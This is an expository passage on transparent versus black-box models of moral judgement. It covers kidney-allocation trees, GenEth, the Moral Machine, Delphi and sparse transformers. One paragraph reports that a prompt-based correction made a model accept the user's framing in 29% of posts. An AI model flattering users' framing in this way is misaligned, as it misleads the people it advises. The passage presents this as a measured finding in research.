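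Suppose a third case had the same scores as case 1, but the ethicists chose to wait. Any set of bounds that accepts case 1 would also accept this one, so no principle could fit both. GenEth largely avoids this problem by learning only from cases on which ethicists agree about the relevant features, how far each action satisfies or violates the duties, and which action is better. If a contradiction did get in, the ethicists would have to change a verdict or find a morally relevant difference that the scores had missed.

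*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes two related systems, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for the care of older people. Like the system they are related to, both learn a principle for when one action should take precedence over another. People can correct all three by adding a new case, which can change the principle without overturning any earlier verdict, provided that some principle fits every case. The kidney tree lacks this protection, so someone who edits one branch has to check the other cases separately.

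### Whose inconsistency is it?

Experts may rarely agree on the questions where people most want help. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant discussed which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices.

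The participants disagreed about which facts were relevant and how to use them. Some thought a patient with children should have priority, while others found this unfair to people without children. One participant gave the same weight to having one child as to having two, because losing a parent is an enormous loss either way. Another considered dependents only when the patients' expected years of life were close. Some added up points for each patient, and others ruled out minor differences until a single fact decided the matter.

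Simple models capture this variety poorly. Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise changed how a feature counted, which a plain weighted sum cannot represent. Many said that weighing features was closest to their own strategy, but they could give only a rough order of importance, so a readable model of their judgements would have to supply exact weights that they did not have.

Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. A program that learned from both statements would find a contradiction, although the participant may have thought of a better reason. If someone corrects the model to match the first statement, the model will be consistent with an opinion the participant no longer holds.

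How to correct an inconsistency depends on its source. If one person has changed their mind, a developer can ask which judgement they now endorse. If several people disagree, a hospital can hold a debate and choose a common policy. If the inconsistency comes from the model itself, an engineer can repair the faulty rule. The tree shows that drinking counts only against younger patients, but it doesn't show how that rule arose.

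Keswani and colleagues argue that "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". A person may understand every weight in a model and still reject how it reaches decisions about patients. The researchers also point out that people justify their decisions through an "iterative exchange", responding to questions and objections and sometimes reconsidering. A fixed set of rules or weights can't respond to objections or reconsider a decision.

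Their first point is convincing, and a readable model helps people see when it applies. The second matters less if people can have the exchange with one another. Wang's team edited the medical models during video calls, where a physician explained which parts of the curve on the screen made sense. A hospital committee could discuss the kidney tree in the same way. It may also choose a policy that no member would have followed alone, because treating patients equally can matter more than imitating anyone's reasoning.

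Twenty interviews are too few to measure how common each way of reasoning is, and participants didn't need any experience with kidney allocation. But unlike the experiments on X-rays and loans, the interviews were about moral judgement, and they show why correcting a moral model is harder than correcting a factual mistake. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights, modelling people individually, and using citizens' assemblies to agree on shared policies.

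### Retraining a black box

A developer can also try to correct a model that nobody can read by retraining it on the contradictions that testers have found. In one version of this method, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,[f(x) - f(x')]^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures its errors on ordinary examples, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are its answers to a matched pair, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement between them matters.

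For GPT-5.5's answers about the woman and the man in the apocalypse questions, the term in brackets is $1.04 - 6.10 = -5.06$. It becomes zero whenever the two answers are equal, whether both are 1.04, 6.10 or their average, 3.57. The developer could instead specify a target for both answers, but would then have to decide which answer is right, as with the kidney tree.

Retraining works on cases that people describe in their own words, most of which a readable model with a short list of features can't handle. It also doesn't require anyone to find the cause of the contradiction, and it may improve the model's answers to similar pairs that nobody tested.

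The difficulty in correcting an inconsistency is finding out what else has changed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* illustrates this, although its researchers rewarded a model for arguing well instead of training it on contradictory pairs. The model became less sensitive to the order of options in moral dilemmas, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became more sensitive to order when judging which of two arguments was better. Reversing the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

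The researchers also tried to correct the original model without training, by adding four example answers to its instructions. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%, and called 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five. A developer who checked only the order of the options would have judged this the better correction.

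Further testing can limit the risk but not remove it. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 new matched pairs, chosen at random from the cases the model will handle, and finds no contradictions. If the true rate of contradictions is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about three pairs in 1,000 are contradictory. Among a million pairs, there could still be almost 3,000 contradictions. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of pair that the developer didn't sample.

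The developer also can't easily tell whether retraining has removed a cause of the inconsistency or only hidden its effects on the tested pairs. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to keep attention off gender words, but the networks still used gender, because the training penalised only attention to those words, which is just one visible sign of using gender.

After the first repair to the kidney tree, by contrast, an auditor can check all ten pairs of its five endings and prove that exactly one pair still treats patients differently by age. This proof covers only the features the tree receives, so the auditor would still have to test any language model that supplies them.

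## How much accuracy does transparency cost?

A readable model is easier to check and repair than a retrained black box, but it may give more wrong answers. In moral tasks, a "wrong" answer is usually one that differs from the answers people gave. How much the extra wrong answers matter therefore depends on how much those people agreed with one another and whether their answers deserve copying.

### The best possible score

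A model that gives one answer per dilemma matches the most people by choosing the most common answer. If $q_i$ is the share of people who gave the most common answer to dilemma $i$, the noise ceiling over $n$ dilemmas is

$$C = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}.$$

Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half the dilemmas and 60 to 40 on the other half. A model that always predicts the majority answer would then match $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60) = 0.75$ of the answers, and no model can match more.

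Now suppose a readable model scores 70% and a black box scores 74%. Since 25 errors in every 100 answers are unavoidable, the readable model makes five avoidable errors for every one the black box makes. The four-point gap in their scores can make this difference look minor.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. If they compare a model's answers with the majority verdict on each dilemma, instead of with every person's answer, a model that always gives the majority verdict scores 100% on these same dilemmas.

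It is easy to overestimate the ceiling when each dilemma has only a few answers. Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a dilemma, so that the true ceiling is 50%. If three people answer it, all three agree a quarter of the time, and two of the three agree the rest of the time. On average, the most common answer covers $\tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 0.75$ of the answers. A researcher who took 75% as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that a model with 50% accuracy could do better.

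A high score can require inconsistency. Suppose 60% of people blame a man for some act and 40% blame a woman for the same act. A model that blames the man and excuses the woman matches 60% of the answers. One that treats them alike matches only 50%, whichever verdict it gives. Consistency therefore lowers accuracy by ten percentage points here, whether the model is transparent or a black box.

### Tables with named columns

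Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who designs readable models, disputes the assumption that transparent models must be less accurate. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on well-prepared tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of previous arrests.

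She expected this for two main reasons. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. And people who can read a model may notice problems in the data, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, then fix them and train a better model.

One reply is that a simple, accurate model may exist and still be hard to find. Another is that the argument concerns data in tables, while most moral questions are written in sentences. The choice of readable model also matters, because some are much more flexible than others.

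Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. The task was regression (predicting a number) for 137 datasets and classification (here, choosing between two categories) for the other 79. The sixteen include four methods counted twice, once for each task. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to six questions on a path, because deeper trees would be too large to read.

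| Task | Most accurate | In between | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | Additive models with boosted curves; short formulas found by search | Neural additive models; weighted sums with squares and products of features | Plain weighted sums, decision trees, comparison with the most similar past cases |
| Choosing between two categories | Additive models with boosted curves, by a small margin | Nearly everything else, with no clear order | Naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities |

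How well each method predicted a number depended a good deal on the kind of data. Plain weighted sums did badly where the relationships were curved, while the short formulas did especially well. When one feature was closely tied to the outcome, all the methods performed similarly. There were almost no such patterns in classification. Billa and colleagues advise people to try several methods on their own data.

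None of the sixteen models was a black box, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring transparency. It does show how much is lost by choosing a simpler readable model over a more flexible one. The results suggest that that loss may often be small for classifications, such as verdicts of "blame" or "no blame", but a plain weighted sum could lose more when predicting degrees of blame. Both points are inferences, because the datasets were general-purpose and the researchers did not single out moral ones.

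The study does support the first reply to Rudin. One method searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but training them took about a hundred times as long. The extra time hardly matters for a hospital that trains one tree a year, but it could matter for a company that retrains its model every hour.

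Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and others as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. The comparison mostly covered additive models, so it can't establish whether short trees or rule lists are less accurate.

### Using a black box to improve a readable model

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) measured the loss of accuracy directly for moral choices in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, the experiment about self-driving cars that Goel and colleagues also used. In each one, an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They built a readable model of people's choices, trained a neural network on the same decisions, and used the network to find what the readable model had missed.

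The readable model is a weighted sum. Each group of pedestrians has a value

$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m,$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ in the group, $u_i$ is the weight for that type, $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the weight of that principle. There were 20 types of character and, at first, two principles. One counted against a group if saving it required the car to swerve, and the other if its members were crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left group is then

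$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}.$$

This model has 22 weights, and the neural network has more than 3,000. The network did better once it had enough decisions to learn from, so people's choices contained patterns the 22 weights couldn't express.

The obvious way to find those patterns is to look for dilemmas where the readable model is furthest from what people chose. This works badly on a large dataset. Let $f(x)$ be the true pattern in people's choices, $g(x)$ the readable model's prediction, and $y$ the recorded answer, which equals $f(x)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is

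$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - g(x))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right] + \sigma^2.$$

Only the first term on the right reflects a fault in the model. With enough dilemmas, the largest errors will mostly be those where the noise was extreme.

In the dilemma with the largest error, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, over 99% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, whereas the readable model had predicted about 12% and the network 17%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas of the same kind, and in those only 11% to 26% of people had chosen to kill the humans. They attribute the result to noise, but chance could hardly turn 17% into 99% among 649 people, so something probably went wrong in recording this dilemma. Either way, changing the model to fit this result would have made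 the model worse.

The researchers therefore compared the readable model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The network has learned from millions of choices, so one strange dilemma barely affects it. This comparison is better when the network's errors add less distortion than the noise in the data. They assumed this was the case once the network predicted choices better than the readable model did.

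### What the network revealed

The two models' predictions differed most when the car had to either swerve into an animal that was crossing legally or stay on course and kill a human who was crossing illegally. Most people saved the human, as the network predicted, but the readable model often predicted that they would save the animal.

An example with invented weights shows why. Suppose a human is worth 1.2 and a dog 0.2, and the penalties are 0.6 for swerving and 0.8 for crossing illegally. The human's side is worth $1.2 - 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ and the dog's side 0.2, so the model predicts that only about 40% of people would save the human. Giving every human a higher weight would correct this prediction, but it would also make the model favour the larger group more strongly whenever two groups of people differ in size.

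The researchers instead added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. In the invented example, giving this principle a weight of 1.5 raises the human's side to 1.3 and the prediction to 75%. The researchers used the network to find where the readable model failed, but they had to work out why and put the missing principle into words themselves.

They did this four times. The first round added six contrasts, including humans against animals and young against old. The second added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people. The third added combinations of two conditions, and the fourth added combinations of three. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case in which people picked a given option higher than a randomly chosen case in which they rejected it. Guessing would give an AUC of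 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The two principles alone | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Character weights alone | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Both, the starting point | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| After round 1 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After round 2 | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| After round 3 | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| After round 4 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

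At the start, the readable model was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network, which is 12 fewer correct choices in every 1,000. It had about 96% of the network's advantage over random guessing. After four rounds, the two models were equally accurate, and only a small difference in AUC remained.

The 80.4% in the last row is probably too high for a ceiling, so there is probably less room for a better model than it appears. Agrawal and colleagues point out that they calculated it on the same answers it was meant to predict. The whole Moral Machine collected roughly 40 million decisions on millions of different dilemmas, so many dilemmas must have had few answers. With so few answers, the share of people who gave the most common one overstates agreement.

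Goel and colleagues' attention model was 77.1% accurate, barely better than the final readable model, although the two scores come from different selections of Moral Machine dilemmas. On these figures alone, a developer would have little reason to choose the attention model for its accuracy.

Improving the readable model's accuracy made it more complicated. Anyone could take in the original 22 weights in a minute or two. One feature of the final model was whether, in a choice between humans and animals, the car was heading towards humans who were crossing illegally. To find out how much illegal crossing counts, a reader would have to add up several weights. The researchers published every weight and call the model entirely interpretable. It is still decomposable, but it must be less simulatable than the original model.

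### How much data there is

A black-box model needs a lot of data before it predicts better than a transparent one. With small samples of Moral Machine decisions, the transparent models predicted people's choices better than the neural network did.

Research on gambling choices shows the same pattern. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition to predict which of two gambles people would prefer. With results for 90 pairs of gambles, models based on psychological theory tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories equalled it and needed far less data to do well.

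Gambles have no moral content, but the same reason probably applies to moral judgements. A readable model builds in assumptions about how people decide, and good assumptions make up for missing data. A hospital committee that has recorded its verdicts on 200 patients has little data, as the early competitors did, so it might lose no accuracy by using a weighted sum.

### Copying people's double standards

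A developer might not want to keep some of the patterns that made the Moral Machine model more accurate. After the researchers added the principle favouring humans over animals, the model began to make errors on dilemmas that set criminals against animals, because people often did not apply the principle to criminals. The researchers then added a separate feature for these cases.

Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this in a new experiment in which people chose whether to save a human or a dog. Participants saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than homeless men, old men or other adult men. They interpret the difference as dehumanisation. Someone who believes that every human life comes before a dog's would consider the more accurate model worse.

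A second pattern is closer to inconsistency. When there was no crossing signal, participants couldn't tell whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, and they gave more benefit of the doubt to those whom people generally preferred to save. If the car was heading for the woman or the athlete in a pair, they treated that person as about halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. If it was heading for the man or the fat person, they treated that person almost as an illegal crosser.

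A model that reproduces this double standard will match more answers than one that gives everyone the same benefit of the doubt. In the readable model, the double standard has to appear as a feature with a weight, so someone can see it, set the weight to zero and measure how much agreement is lost. The network had learned the same patterns from the data, but its 3,000 parameters don't show them explicitly.

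### Moral judgement in free text

The Moral Machine describes every case with the same short list of characters and circumstances, which a tree can split on. Free text has no such list, but a language model can fill in the features first, as with the kidney tree. If it fills in three features and gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right in only about 86% of cases ($0.95^3$). Not every mistake changes the verdict, but even a perfect tree can't correct those that do.

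Another solution is to score a text by its individual words. In *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*, a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, De Leeuw (2023) tested MoralStrength, a readable list of about 1,000 words scored for how strongly each expresses moral concerns such as care, fairness or loyalty. Its creators had found it did better than the leading methods on a collection of tweets. De Leeuw tried it on sentences from *Suspect*, a text-based detective game in which annotators had marked the morally significant actions.

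MoralStrength found moral content in only 31.6% of the marked sentences. It missed "You slap someone" because "slap" wasn't in the list. It gave washing one's hands the highest possible score for purity, and it classed an attempt to break into a car as harm because the description contained the word "destruction".

De Leeuw had planned to compare the word list with an opaque model, but that model gave inconsistent results because it had too little training data. Five students, including De Leeuw, labelled the sentences instead, and their labels stood in for an ideal black box. The 31.6% therefore measures how far the word list fell short of human readers in one game, not how much accuracy a black box would have added.

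The thesis does illustrate how transparency helps people find the causes of mistakes. De Leeuw could trace the mistake about slapping to a missing word, and anyone could correct it by adding the word. Other mistakes come from the design, because a list that scores words separately can't distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing a bear to please one.

Delphi, a neural network trained to predict moral judgements, gets both of those cases right. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements from American crowdworkers about everyday situations. They reported that it predicted the correct judgement for 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Nobody could read all of its 11 billion parameters, which would take about 350 years at one second each.

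*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) updates the earlier account and adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4, an early version of which appeared in 2023. Both comparison models are old, so Delphi's lead over them is weak evidence that it would outperform current language models.

The 92.8% is also hard to compare with the Moral Machine scores. Three crowdworkers rated each of 1,000 answers as plausible or not, and the majority decided. People who would have answered differently may still find an answer plausible, so disagreement lowers this kind of score much less than it lowers the share of individual choices a model can match. Subtracting 31.6% from 92.8% also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a word list, because the two scores come from different texts and measures.

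### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether explicit rules could make Delphi more reliable and easier to understand. Their hybrid system judges a case such as "shooting a bear to save your child" in four steps:

- it rewords the case in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child";
- Delphi judges each version and each part, while rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add judgements of their own;
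- the system links judgements that conflict with one another;
- a solver looks for the set of judgements that best satisfies the logical constraints, and the final verdict follows from that set.

A reader can see in the resulting diagram which judgements the solver kept and which it rejected. For "mass genocide for greater good", for example, the final verdict is negative, and the diagram contains a positive judgement of achieving a greater good and negative judgements of genocide, some from Delphi and some from the rules.

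The hybrid's accuracy was 2.0% lower than Delphi's on ordinary examples and 3.7% higher on morally extreme cases that visitors to Delphi's website had made up to trick it. Jiang's team considers the loss minimal because accuracy and interpretability often conflict. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 35% of its cases were extreme. But a developer might reasonably accept several extra mistakes about rudeness to avoid one approval of genocide.

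This loss of accuracy was measured on moral text, but the resulting system is only partly transparent. Most of the judgements in the diagram still come from Delphi, and a reader can't see why Delphi made them. The rules also depend on a second language model, which has to infer that shooting a bear may kill it before "do not kill" can apply.

The effect on consistency is less certain. The solver resolves conflicts within one case. It uses several wordings of that case, so it could make verdicts less sensitive to rewording. But it doesn't compare separate cases, so if Delphi judges a man and a woman differently for the same act, the diagram for each verdict can still look coherent.

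Jiang and colleagues measured unequal treatment directly in a test of Delphi without the rules. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that a fair system would affirm every right for every group. Delphi did not affirm 1.3% of the statements, most often for groups such as the poor and the homeless.

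To correct this, they asked people to review about 78,000 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and retrained the network with the corrected answers. The failure rate fell to 0.7%. The new version, Delphi+, is as opaque as the original, so the improvement came from better examples rather than readable rules.

### Language models built to be readable

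Developers could avoid choosing between a word list and a black box if they could build a language model that people can read. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) by training small language models on computer code and forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. With so few connections left, they could isolate the ones that carried out a simple task, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

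The main drawback was that these models needed far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, much as the search for small trees took far longer than ordinary training. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore lose accuracy, because the same money buys a much less capable model.

Closing quotation marks has a known right answer and depends on very little context, so we can only infer from it how much accuracy readable language models would lose in moral judgement. Deciding whether a man wronged his partner by spending their savings requires knowledge of promises, money and relationships. Even in a model with few connections, the part that produces this judgement might be too large for anyone to follow.
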